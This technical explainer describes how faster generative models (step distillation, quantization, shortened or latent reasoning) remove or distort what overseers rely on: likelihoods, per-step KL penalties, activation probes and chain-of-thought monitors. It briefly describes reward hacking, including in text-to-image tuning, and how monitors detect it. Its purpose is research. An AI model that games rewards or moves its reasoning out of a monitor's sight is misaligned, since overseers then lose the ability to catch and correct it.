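# How faster generative models affect oversight: step distillation, quantization and compressed reasoning

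## What models expose as they run, and how they are made faster

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, video, sound or text resembling the data it learned from. Diffusion and flow models, which dominate image and video generation, start from random noise and remove it over many small steps. Language models write text one piece at a time. Both need a lot of computation per output. Developers have reduced it by cutting the number of steps, using lower-precision arithmetic, shortening the reasoning a model writes, or moving that reasoning out of text.

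Some of what speed-ups cut is useful to the people who oversee these models. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Much of this work needs more than the finished output. It may need the probability the model gave to that output, a half-finished image, the numbers inside the network, or the reasoning text that came before an answer. Each of these is an oversight input, meaning a quantity or record that an oversight method must obtain from the model. A speed-up can destroy an oversight input without making the output look any worse.

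### How noise becomes an image

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling good images. The developer takes an image from the training set, fades it and adds random noise:

noisy image = α × image + σ × noise

As the image gets noisier, α shrinks and σ grows, until almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives the noisy image and learns to estimate the noise in it. To make a new image, a program called a sampler starts from pure noise, passes it through the network, removes a little of the estimated noise, and repeats. The original denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), from 2020, takes 1,000 of these steps, according to *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to make such models faster.

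Each DDPM step is partly random. The network computes the centre of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and the sampler draws the next state from it. Since a Gaussian has a simple formula for its density, anyone with a record of the run can calculate how probable each step was.

A flow model has no randomness after the starting noise. Let time t run from 0, where the state x is pure noise, to 1, where it is a finished image. The network computes a velocity v(x, t), the direction and speed at which the state should move at that moment, and the sampler takes a short step of length h:

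x(t + h) = x(t) + h · v(x(t), t)

A diffusion model can also run this way, because a deterministic path passes through the same distributions of noisy images as the random one. The two kinds of model are similar for most purposes.

The sampler needs many steps because of how the network learns its velocity. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-Based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which joins some noise to a training image with a straight line and trains the network to output the line's direction. Many such lines pass through or near any given point, but the network can output only one velocity there, so it learns the average. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) therefore describes the velocity as pointing towards the average of the clean images consistent with the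 current noisy one. At the start, every image is consistent with the noise, so a single large step would land on the average of everything that fits the prompt, which is a blur. After a small step, fewer images are consistent with the noisy one, so the average sharpens a little and the velocity changes. These changes make the path bend, and the sampler has to take small steps to follow it.

Because of this, rough structure emerges before detail, and people can steer the process. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that adding a term to the velocity can direct the path towards what a user wants, a technique called guidance.

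The usual unit of compute for sampling is the function evaluation, one pass through the neural network. Boffi, Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2025), in *How to build a consistency model*, write that a sample normally takes tens to hundreds of evaluations, while Ai and colleagues give 100 to 1,000 for high quality. The number depends on the sampler and the desired quality. Classifier-free guidance, a common form of guidance, runs the network twice per step, so a 50-step image takes 100 evaluations. Mao and colleagues note that large video models can take minutes per clip on data-centre hardware.

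A normal run produces a series of intermediate states, each slightly less noisy than the last. In many systems these are compressed representations that a decoder must expand into a viewable picture. If the steps are random, each step also has a probability. Computing the log-likelihood of the finished image (the logarithm of the probability density the model assigns to it) takes the extra work of adding up a correction along the entire path.

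### How a language model writes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It reads the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one, appends it, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on what came before:

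p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of a language model's output is the product of its token probabilities, so a three-token answer with token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Getting this likelihood takes almost no extra computation, whereas a diffusion or flow model needs a long calculation to get the likelihood of its output. This difference explains much of why speed-ups cause different problems for the two kinds of model.

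In each pass, the network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. Image generators also have activations at every step. Activations encode information that may never appear in the output, and researchers can read some of it even though the numbers are unlabeled.

Many current language models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) distinguishes prompting an ordinary chat model to work step by step, as people used to do, from training reasoning models to do so through reinforcement learning, as developers do now. Reinforcement learning rewards good final answers, so it in effect searches for reasoning that helps the model reach them. This is a reason to expect the text to contain reasoning the model actually uses, though some of that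 reasoning may be missing. OpenAI also points out that a larger network does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations and leave less in the text.

### Taking fewer steps

The first speedups came from better samplers, which follow the bent path more accurately and cut the number of evaluations from 1,000 to tens without changing the network. Below about ten steps, the errors become visible. Reducing the number of steps further requires training. The main approach is step distillation, in which a student model learns to reach in one or a few steps the result that its teacher reaches in many.

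In progressive distillation, the student learns to match in one step the result the teacher reaches in two, then becomes the teacher for the next round. Each round halves the number of steps, so ten rounds would reduce a 1,024-step sampler to a single step. This takes less compute than training the student to jump straight from noise to the teacher's final image, which requires a full teacher run for every training example.

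A consistency model relies instead on the fact that all points on one path have the same end. The developer takes two neighbouring points on a path, has the network predict the end from each, and trains it to make the predictions match. A network that always output the same grey square would also produce matching predictions, so the design forces the network to return its input unchanged when that input is already at the clean end of the path. This ties the last prediction to a real image, and training extends the constraint back towards the noise. As *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) notes, a developer can train such a model from a teacher or on its own.

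Boffi and colleagues treat both methods as ways of learning one object, the flow map. A flow map Φ takes a state at one time on the path and carries it directly to another time:

Φ(x(t), t, s) = x(s)

A consistency model is the special case of a flow map that always jumps to the finished image. Progressive distillation relies on the fact that a jump from t to r followed by a jump from r to s must land where a single jump from t to s lands. A full flow map lets the user choose one jump or several. Boffi and colleagues show that as a jump shrinks to nothing, its slope becomes the original velocity at that point. A user can therefore in principle recover the original path from the flow map, though following it is as slow as before. A model that only jumps to the finished image provides less information for recovering that path.

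Other students do not learn the teacher's path. Score distillation and adversarial distillation train the student to produce a collection of outputs that resembles the teacher's outputs or real images. The student may then turn a given piece of noise into a quite different image from the one its teacher would have made. Many recent systems combine these objectives with path-following ones, so calling a model "distilled" gives little information about what it retains from its teacher.

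For language models, "distillation" usually means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Step distillation doesn't change the model's size. Lai and colleagues describe it as training a student to reproduce the teacher's path or outputs in far fewer steps, and they treat shrinking the network as a separate matter. The student often starts as a copy of the teacher's weights, so each pass takes about as much compute as the teacher's, and the saving comes from running fewer passes. A small language model distilled from a larger one is a different network with different activations, but it still generates text token by token, with a probability for each token, whereas a one-step image generator no longer goes through the teacher's sequence of steps.

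### Cheaper arithmetic and less text

Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers at lower precision, for example with 4 bits per number instead of 16. This saves memory and time on each pass without changing the number of passes, but it introduces small rounding errors throughout the network. Mao and colleagues group it with pruning and simplified attention as methods that reduce the resources each pass needs.

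Only language models can be made faster by shortening their reasoning. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and each token requires a pass through the model. A developer can cap the length, run the model at a lower effort setting, or reward brevity during training. These methods keep the reasoning in text but make it shorter. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length among the training pressures that could make a chain of thought less useful to a monitor, since they create an incentive to reason less.

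Latent reasoning goes further than compressing the text. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, defines it as reasoning through continuous internal representations instead of explicit tokens. In the version that *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examines, the model feeds its hidden state at the end of each pass back in as the next input, a fixed number of times, before it starts writing its answer. The answer's tokens still have ordinary probabilities, but these now depend on numerical states that nobody can read directly. Latent reasoning can save many steps, as *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that existing methods typically use only around ten latent tokens. A related design, recurrent depth, passes a hidden state through the same layers several times before each token, so the model can do more computation between tokens and can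 still write a chain of thought.

### What oversight takes from a run

| Oversight input | Where it arises | A method that uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-likelihood of an output | The whole path of an image generator, or the product of token probabilities | Preference training, which raises the probability of outputs people prefer |
| Per-step probabilities | Each random denoising step, or each token | A KL penalty, which charges a model for drifting from a reference model during training |
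| Intermediate states | The partly denoised images along the path | Guidance, which can steer a generation away from unwanted content |
| Activations | Inside every pass through the network | A probe that looks for signs of misbehaviour |
| Reasoning text | Before an answer or action | A monitor that reads the chain of thought |

The first two rows concern training more than surveillance. Developers use reinforcement learning and preference data to move a model towards behaviour that people approve of, and many standard algorithms for doing this use the probability the model assigns to its own outputs. Ai and colleagues give this as a main reason for making likelihoods fast to compute.

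A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline method, which is to collect labelled examples, record the activations of one layer on each, and fit a logistic regression that separates the labels. Such a probe needs so little compute that it can run all the time. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, where a model scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that routinely uses activation probes as its lowest layer, with a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent above them.

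Unlike a reader of text, a probe depends on the exact numbers in a particular layer of a particular network, so changes to those numbers can break it.

Chain-of-thought monitors are usually language models themselves. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text behind them. Reading this text may let a monitor catch an intention before it becomes an action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with contributors from several AI developers and research groups, recommends investing in the method but warns that it is imperfect and may be fragile. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that saw the reasoning.

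A model's monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from what the monitor can see. It depends on the monitor as well as the model. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) counts actions, outputs and other available evidence as inputs a monitor can use, so a monitor that loses one input may still have others. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) lists actions and activations as possible sources, but says the company has so far also relied on the chain of thought.

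### Four things a speed-up can do to an input

For any pairing of a speed-up with an oversight input, there are four possible outcomes:

- The input is absent. The faster model has no such quantity, or nobody has a procedure for extracting it.
- The input is available only at full cost. Someone can still compute it, but only through the long calculation that the speed-up exists to avoid.
- The input is present but changed, so that tools built for the original model misread it.
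- The input is intact, and the old tools work about as well as before.

How a speed-up affects oversight depends on both the speed-up and the input that the oversight method uses. A one-step image generator has no intermediate images to inspect, but its single pass still produces activations. Effects can also differ within the same family of speed-ups. According to Ai and colleagues, most few-step generators can no longer compute likelihoods at all, while a few still can but need hundreds of evaluations along the full path.

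A changed input is easier to overlook than a missing one, which stops the tool that needs it from running. Suppose a developer trains a probe on a model's activations, then quantizes the model and keeps using the same probe. The probe will still return a score for every input, but the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the old alarm threshold still fits. To find out, the developer has to test the probe on labelled examples run through the quantized model.

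This is why quantization and step distillation need separate assessments, even though both are called efficiency methods. A 50-step image generator at 4-bit precision still takes 50 steps and passes through 50 noisy states. If its steps are random, each one still has a calculable probability. Rounding shifts all of these values, perhaps by too little to matter. A one-step student of the same generator may run at full precision and produce none of those states. Showing that a safety tool still works after quantization therefore gives almost no evidence about whether it works after step distillation. Developers can also apply both to one model, and Mao and colleagues count distillation after compression among the field's open problems. An overseer of such a model has to check which of the old tools' inputs still exist, and then whether the tools still give correct results on them.

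## The probability of an output: why few-step generators lose it

Calculating how likely a flow model was to generate an image requires following the path that leads to that image. Step distillation is designed to avoid following that path, so it also removes this way of calculating the probability.

Strictly speaking, the quantity is a probability density. These models treat pixel values as continuous, so any exact image has probability zero, and the useful number is the probability per unit of volume around it. The density can be far larger than 1 where a lot of probability is concentrated in a small region.

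### How density changes along a path

A small cloud of noise points around a state x moves with the velocity field. The density falls if the points spread apart, because the same probability covers more volume, and rises if they crowd together.

In one dimension, a short step of length h moves x to x + h · v(x, t). Two points a tiny distance apart end up 1 + h · v′ times as far apart, where v′ is the slope of the velocity, so the density gets divided by that factor. An image has d values instead of one, and the volume of the cloud grows by a factor of about 1 + h · div v. The divergence, div v, is the sum of d slopes: how fast the first component of the velocity changes with the first value, plus how fast the second changes with the second, and so on. Since ln(1 + h · div v) is close to h · div v for small h, each step lowers the log-density by h · div v. Shrinking the steps gives two linked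 equations and their solution:

dx/dt = v(x, t)

d log p/dt = −div v(x, t)

log p₁(x₁) = log p₀(x₀) − ∫₀¹ div v(x(t), t) dt

The term log p₀(x₀) is easy to compute because the starting noise is Gaussian, but the integral takes much more computation. To evaluate it for an image the model did not just generate, a program follows the path backwards from the image to its noise and adds up the divergence along the way. Some watermark readers also trace images back to their noise.

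Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* to compute likelihoods for diffusion models. They called the likelihoods exact, which is true in principle, but in practice the accuracy depends on small steps and an accurate divergence. Computing all d slopes takes about d passes through the network, and d is 3,072 even for a 32 × 32 colour image. Most people use Hutchinson's estimator instead. It draws a random vector ε, measures how the velocity responds to a nudge in that direction, and multiplies the response by ε. Over many draws the cross-terms average out to zero, which leaves the divergence. A single draw takes little compute but gives a noisy estimate, and Ai and colleagues report a variance of around 1.8 million at each time step.

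### A worked example with one number

Suppose that an "image" is a single number, that the noise follows a bell curve of width 1, written N(0, 1), and that the data follow N(0, s²) with s = 0.01. Mixing noise and data along straight lines gives a bell curve at every time t, with variance (1 − t)² + t²s². Every point has to move towards zero in proportion to its distance from it, so the velocity is x multiplied by the divergence, and the divergence is

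div v = (t s² − (1 − t)) / ((1 − t)² + t² s²)

This fraction is the derivative of ½ ln((1 − t)² + t²s²), so its integral from 0 to 1 is ln s = ln 0.01 = −4.61. The log-density therefore rises by 4.61. This makes the density 100 times higher, as it should be, because a bell curve 100 times narrower must be 100 times taller.

Now try to get the integral from a single evaluation. At t = 0 the divergence is −1. At t = 0.99 it is about −50, and at t = 1 it is +1, which has the wrong sign. None of them is close to −4.61. A few evenly spaced evaluations, starting at t = 0, do little better:

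| Evaluations | Estimated integral | Implied rise in density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.00 | 3-fold |
| 2 | −1.50 | 4-fold |
| 4 | −2.08 | 8-fold |
| 8 | −2.71 | 15-fold |
| 100 | −4.52 | 92-fold |
| Exact | −4.61 | 100-fold |

Convergence is slow because half of the total change happens in the last tenth of the path. Generating from this flow is trivial, however, because the whole path just multiplies the starting noise by 0.01. A one-step student that learned this multiplication would produce flawless outputs without ever computing a divergence.

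### Getting a density out of the jump itself

The student's training compares where it lands with where it ought to land. Nothing in that comparison involves the density. In the one-number example, though, someone could still recover it from the jump: the slope of 0.01 · x₀ is 0.01, and −ln 0.01 is 4.61. The general version is the change-of-variables formula, which *A Long-Short Flow-Map Perspective for Drifting Models* (2026) gives as the way to compute a one-step generator's likelihood in principle:

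log p₁(x₁) = log p₀(x₀) − log |det J|

J is the Jacobian, a d × d table of how each output value changes with each input value, and its determinant measures how much the jump stretches or squeezes volume. Filling in the table takes about d function evaluations (Rehman, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025, *FALCON*). For that 32 × 32 image, a generator that produces an output in one evaluation would need about 3,000 to find that output's density.

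The formula also assumes that only one piece of noise leads to each image. The original flow satisfies this because its paths never cross. A trained student only approximates the flow, and Rehman and colleagues point out that its jump may not be invertible. For example, if a student outputs the absolute value of its noise, both −2 and 2 lead to the output 2, so the true density there is twice what the formula gives from either one. With images, nobody has a practical way to list every piece of noise that produces the same output. If the student maps a whole region of noise onto a lower-dimensional set, its outputs have no density in the ordinary sense.

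Rehman and colleagues deal with this by adding a loss that penalises the network when a jump forwards and then back does not return to its starting point. They prove that the formula is valid when this loss is zero, even if the student has not reproduced its teacher's path. The formula then gives the density of the student's own outputs, which most of the alternatives below do not. But the method still needs the full Jacobian, and they designed it for small molecules. The largest molecule in later tests had 189 coordinates.

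Text generators built as flows can have the same problem. *Scaling Categorical Flow Maps* (2026) applies flow maps to categories, such as the entries of a vocabulary. The path integral gives the density of one final list of numbers, but the output is whichever category has the largest number in that list. The probability of that category is the total density over every list that would produce it, so even the full path integral for one list does not give the probability. An ordinary language model computes this probability as it generates each token.

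### Impossible values on real images

Researchers usually report image likelihoods in bits per dimension. They take the negative log-likelihood in base 2, adjust for the 256 levels a pixel value can have, and divide by the number of dimensions, d. Lower values mean higher probability. An uncompressed image takes 8 bits per dimension, and Song and colleagues reached 2.99 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 photographs of animals and vehicles. The average for a model that assigns valid probabilities cannot fall below zero, and reaching zero would require predicting every pixel value with certainty.

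The flow model that Ai and colleagues used as their teacher gets 3.12 on CIFAR-10 with 1,024 steps. For MeanFlow, a flow map that makes good images in one step, they got −97.59. They computed this by integrating the divergence of MeanFlow's velocity for vanishingly short jumps in a single step. The figure is therefore a very coarse approximation of the path integral, not the density of MeanFlow's actual jump.

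Image quality does not reveal the problem. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. MeanFlow's one-step FID is 2.80, compared with 2.60 for the teacher with 200 steps.

The undistilled teacher also fails when it takes only one step, with a value of −111.19, so the failure here comes from the low step count rather than a defect introduced by distillation. Distillation makes short runs good enough to use for generating images, but it doesn't do the same for computing likelihoods.

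With two, four and eight steps, MeanFlow gets −46.63, −21.26 and −9.00. Each doubling roughly halves the distance from the teacher's 3.12. This would happen if nearly all the error came from a single evaluation on a steep stretch, like the one at t = 0.99 in the example, and was multiplied by the step length. If the halving continued, getting within 0.1 of the teacher's value would take about 1,000 steps.

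### Distilling the path and the density together

Ai and colleagues propose training the student to jump along both equations at once. Their method, fast flow joint distillation (F2D2), adds a second output to a flow map. For a jump from time t to time s, the network predicts an average velocity u and an average rate of change D for the log-density:

x(s) = x(t) + (s − t) · u

log p(s) = log p(t) + (s − t) · D

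In the one-number example, a perfect D for the jump from 0 to 1 would be 4.61, obtained in one evaluation.

The training has four parts, two for each output. For vanishingly short jumps, u must match the velocity and D must match minus the divergence, which is estimated using Hutchinson's estimator. For longer jumps, both outputs must be self-consistent. In one version, the value of D for a whole jump must equal the average of its values for the two halves, with the second half starting where the first one lands, and u follows the same rule. The network learns long sums from short ones without running the whole path for each training example. On CIFAR-10, this training took about five hours on one eight-GPU machine, after a day of training for the teacher and another for the student.

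Ai and colleagues added F2D2 to MeanFlow and to a "shortcut" model, which is a flow map trained with the two-halves rule. The shortcut model here learned from the teacher. The CIFAR-10 results are below, and the target likelihood is 3.12.

| Steps | MeanFlow: bits / FID | MeanFlow with F2D2: bits / FID | Distilled shortcut with F2D2: bits / FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −9.00 / 4.34 | 2.38 / 3.78 | 3.12 / 5.68 |
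| 4 | −21.26 / 5.14 | 1.34 / 4.37 | 2.87 / 5.96 |
| 2 | −46.63 / 2.84 | 1.63 / 2.59 | 2.38 / 7.35 |
| 1 | −97.59 / 2.80 | 3.51 / 3.02 | 1.62 / 13.76 |

These values are at least possible, and image quality barely suffers. The shortcut model's FID rises from 5.01 to 5.68 at eight steps and from 12.75 to 13.76 at one, while MeanFlow's mostly improves. The estimates are also useful. When Ai and colleagues nudged the starting noise towards a higher predicted likelihood, two-step MeanFlow got a better FID than the 1,024-step flow model.

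The likelihoods are still rough. The shortcut model's one-step value is about half the correct value. MeanFlow's is better at one step than at four, which is odd because the estimate should converge as steps are added. On 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs, where the teacher gets 3.34, the shortcut model gets 3.51 at eight steps and 1.54 at one. Training also has to scale down the huge divergence values, and the results are sensitive to the scaling factor. A tenfold change in that factor moved the one-step CIFAR-10 result from 1.62 to −2.92 in one direction and to 5.60 in the other.

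The exact match at eight steps also deserves some suspicion, because Ai and colleagues stopped training the shortcut models once the average reached the right value. They warn that further training can make the likelihoods worse. A developer must first compute the slow 1,024-step answer to know when to stop.

An average can also be right while the individual values are wrong. On a typical CIFAR-10 image, the shortcut model with F2D2 differs from the teacher by 0.41 bits per dimension at eight steps and by 1.69 at one step. Ai and colleagues consider these per-image estimates good enough for practical use, and they are far better than plain MeanFlow's, which are off by 12 to 100. But the values probably don't vary much between images. For a different diffusion model on CIFAR-10, Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues (2026), in *StAD*, found a standard deviation of 0.58 across 2,048 test images. If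 the teacher's values have a similar, roughly bell-shaped spread, then assigning 3.12 to every image would give an average error of about 0.47. An error of 0.41 is hardly better than that for identifying unusual images.

*Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (OuYang, Yu et al., 2026) introduces a much more accurate successor method. It replaces Hutchinson's estimator during training with a target computed directly from the noise, the training image and the teacher's velocity. On average, this target equals the true divergence, and it is much less noisy. On 64 × 64 photographs of faces, the one-step error per image fell from 0.53 with F2D2 to 0.17, at almost the same FID. The average one-step value is 1.60, against the teacher's 1.75, so most of the remaining error looks like a shift shared by all the images, which would not change their ranking. At eight steps,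 the error is 0.10.

Small errors per dimension add up over a whole image. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, so an error of 0.10 bits per dimension comes to about 1,200 bits. That is tolerable for ranking images, but much too large for comparing the total probability of one image under two similar models.

The second output may also predict the teacher's density rather than the student's. It learns from the divergence along the continuous path, and the losses don't force it to equal the volume change of the student's own jump, although the two would agree if training were perfect. OuYang and colleagues prove bounds on the likelihood error along the teacher's continuous path, but state that the bounds leave out errors from few-step distillation. Comparing the student with its teacher, as the image tests do, would not reveal such errors either.

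Researchers can partly check a model's likelihoods on molecules, because physics gives the relative probability of each configuration. They reweight generated samples by their estimated densities and see whether the correct distribution results. On the 189-coordinate molecule, with 16 evaluations each, the error in the distribution of energies was 10.1 for F2D2, 5.8 for the method of OuYang and colleagues, and 0.9 for that of Rehman and colleagues, which uses the student's own Jacobian. The samples also differ between methods, so these errors don't reflect the likelihoods alone. OuYang and colleagues note that a few outliers can dominate the energy measure. Their method did slightly better on the molecule's overall shape and is about 100 times faster than the Jacobian method.

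### Keeping the full calculation

Another approach keeps the path but reduces the computation needed along it. Jagwani and colleagues train a small network to predict the divergence at each moment. They start from the fact that, across all the states a model can be in at time t, the average divergence equals the average of −v · ∇log p, the velocity multiplied by the slope of the log-density. A diffusion model already supplies both factors. The small network learns how much the true divergence differs from this baseline at each point, and its training never requires the slopes of the velocity.

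On CIFAR-10, the method gets 3.428 bits per dimension, against 3.403 for Hutchinson's estimator, but it uses 250 evaluations instead of 980 and runs 7.24 times faster. On 32 × 32 ImageNet images, its per-image values have a correlation of about 0.98 with the standard ones. In a test with equal computing time, its error was less than half that of a network trained directly on Hutchinson's noisy estimates, which is roughly how F2D2 learns its divergence.

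The lower variance that Jagwani and colleagues count as an advantage may partly reflect a loss of real differences between images. Their CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of 0.44 across images, compared with 0.583 for Hutchinson's estimator. Using two random vectors per evaluation instead of one halves the variance of the estimator's noise, but the standard deviation fell only to 0.580. So most of the spread seems to come from real differences, and the learned divergence appears to understate some of them.

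The method's 250 evaluations are fewer than 980, but still a lot. It also requires a model that follows a path from noise to output, so it doesn't help with a student that only jumps to the end.

Some few-step generators keep the information needed to compute a likelihood. A consistency trajectory model learns jumps between any two times, unlike a plain consistency model (*Bidirectional Consistency Models*, 2024). *Consistency Trajectory Models* (Kim et al., 2023) introduced this kind of model, which reached an FID of 1.73 on CIFAR-10 in one step. It also retains the score function, ∇log p. The score determines the velocity, and the velocity's divergence determines the likelihood. A separate denoising loss keeps the score accurate during training, and *Generalized Consistency Trajectory Models for Image Manipulation* (2024) describes that loss as crucial when sampling takes many steps.

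Kim and colleagues list likelihood computation among the model's abilities, but the calculation still runs along the whole path, so one-step generation doesn't reduce the computation it needs. The result is the density of what the model would generate by following that path in small steps. The one-step image comes from a jump that only approximates the path, so the likelihood describes a slower generator that shares its weights with the one in use.

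### Letting the teacher rate the student's images

A developer who has distilled a model usually still has the teacher, and can run each of the student's images backwards through it to compute a likelihood. This takes a few hundred evaluations per image, which would be an acceptable amount of compute for a spot check of a few thousand images.

The result is how probable the teacher was to make the image. If the student in the one-number example wrongly produces N(0, 0.001²), a range ten times too narrow, all of its outputs lie near zero, where the teacher's density is highest. The teacher's log-density averages 3.68 on the student's outputs and 3.19 on the teacher's own, so the collapsed student scores higher than the teacher.

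The student's own density would reveal the problem. At x = 0.01, an ordinary data point, the teacher's log-density is 3.2 and the student's is −44. Finding out what a generator can no longer produce requires measuring how likely it is to produce real examples, which the teacher's ratings cannot show.

The teacher is the right model to use for assessing whether an image would have been plausible for the original model, but it can't be used to measure how often the deployed model will produce a given output or whether two versions of the student differ. Reinforcement learning that tries to keep a model close to a reference has the same problem, because it needs the probabilities of the model being trained.

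### Was the likelihood any use for spotting unusual inputs?

Overseers can use likelihoods to flag inputs unlike the training data, treating an image with caution if the model assigns it a very low probability. A sceptic can reply that this never worked well, so losing it matters little.

There is good evidence for the reply. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 images. This happened even with Glow, an invertible network that computes its likelihood exactly, so imprecise arithmetic was not the cause. The paper also showed that for one class of Glow models the problem would persist whatever the parameter values. It concluded that the models seemed to capture low-level statistics more than the content of the pictures.

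This is less surprising in high dimensions. If we draw 3,072 independent numbers from N(0, 1), the point with the highest density is all zeros. Its log-density exceeds that of a typical draw by about 1,536 nats, or 0.7 bits per dimension, yet a draw will never look like all zeros. A flat grey picture can likewise have a very high density under an image model without resembling anything the model would make.

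A later paper, *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023), reports that SVHN's official training and test sets have different distributions, which distorts results for models trained on SVHN. This does not explain away the original finding, because those models were trained on CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues also noted that generative models can detect unusual inputs with other measures or modified training. In 2026, Jagwani and colleagues still listed detecting unusual inputs as an application of fast likelihoods.

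The sceptic is right about detectors that only apply a threshold to the raw likelihood, but several improved detectors start from the likelihood and correct it. One subtracts an estimate of the image's complexity, such as the size of its compressed file, so that plain images no longer score higher just for being plain. Another measures how much the likelihood rises when part of the model adapts to that one image. Neither works with a generator that has no likelihood. A rough likelihood may not help much, because both corrections rely on the difference between two large numbers, and an error of 0.4 bits per dimension can be as large as that difference.

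## Keeping a tuned model close to its reference when there are few steps

Developers also need probabilities when they tune an image generator with reinforcement learning. The model makes images, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. Some reward functions, such as HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, are networks trained to predict which images people prefer. Others check a rule, for instance whether text-recognition software can read the words requested in the prompt. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that each captures only part of image quality. A model can therefore raise its score without making better images, which is called reward hacking. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDMD*, give the example of overly bright images, which get higher scores from HPS and PickScore.

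The standard protection is to keep the tuned model close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before the tuning. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ reference)

The KL divergence is the log of the ratio of an output's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference, averaged over the tuned model's outputs. It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference. Reward networks are most reliable on images like the ones they were trained on, so staying near the reference also keeps the reward score meaningful.

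Calculating the divergence between the tuned model and its reference directly requires computing the density of each finished image under both models, which is slow even for a generator that follows its full denoising path. Developers therefore usually penalise divergence at each denoising step instead.

### A penalty on every step

Two methods from 2023, DDPO and DPOK, treat denoising as a series of decisions. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how, at each step, the model receives the prompt and the current noisy image and, as its action, produces the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward comes only after the last step. DDPO maximises the reward alone, while DPOK adds a KL penalty.

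Each action is a draw from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so its log-probability is −|x − μ|²/2σ² plus a constant. Training can then raise the probability of the steps that led to high-scoring images.

The same formula gives the penalty. Suppose the tuned model and the reference use the same σ, but their centres are μ and μ_ref. For any next state x,

log p(x) − log p_ref(x) = (|x − μ_ref|² − |x − μ|²) / 2σ²

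A draw from the tuned model has the form x = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Substituting this turns the bracket into |μ − μ_ref|² + 2σ ε·(μ − μ_ref). The second term averages out to zero, which leaves

KL for one step = |μ − μ_ref|² / 2σ²

Both models start from the same noise distribution, so summing these per-step KL terms along the tuned model's runs gives the KL between whole runs. Each run includes the finished image, and discarding the intermediate states can't increase the KL, so the sum is an upper bound on the KL between finished images. Deng and colleagues rely on this bound, as does *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024).

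The penalty depends heavily on the noise level, σ. If the centres are 0.1 apart and σ is 0.5, the penalty for the step is 0.1²/(2 × 0.5²) = 0.02. The centres are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart, so either model could easily have produced the same sample. If σ is 0.01, the same gap gives a penalty of 50, because the centres are ten standard deviations apart and the two Gaussians barely overlap.

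As σ shrinks to zero, the penalty for any difference grows without limit. A deterministic one-step generator therefore has no usable per-step penalty, because the KL for a given piece of noise is zero if the two outputs are identical and infinite if they are not. The models may still be very similar overall. Suppose the reference multiplies its Gaussian noise by 0.01 and the tuned model multiplies it by 0.011. The KL between the two output distributions is about 0.01, but almost every piece of noise gives two different outputs, so the per-step KL is infinite and the upper bound, though still valid, is uninformative.

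Ordinary flow models are deterministic too, and developers have ways around this. Flow-GRPO, which Wang and colleagues describe, replaces the deterministic path with an equivalent random one. The method in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a record of the run. It adds noise to a finished image, has the tuned and reference models denoise it, and uses the difference in their squared errors to estimate the log-probability ratio. Both techniques need sensible predictions at every noise level, which a student that only learned to jump from pure noise to an image doesn't provide.

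### Adding fresh noise between jumps

A consistency model can also generate in several steps. It jumps to a clean image, the sampler adds fresh noise to that image, and the model jumps again from the new, less noisy state:

next state = α f(x) + σε

The next state is again drawn from a Gaussian, so the per-step KL exists and equals α²|f(x) − f_ref(x)|²/2σ², where f(x) and f_ref(x) are the clean images predicted by the tuned and reference models. *ROCM* (Shekhar and Zhang, 2025) uses this KL as a penalty when tuning consistency models.

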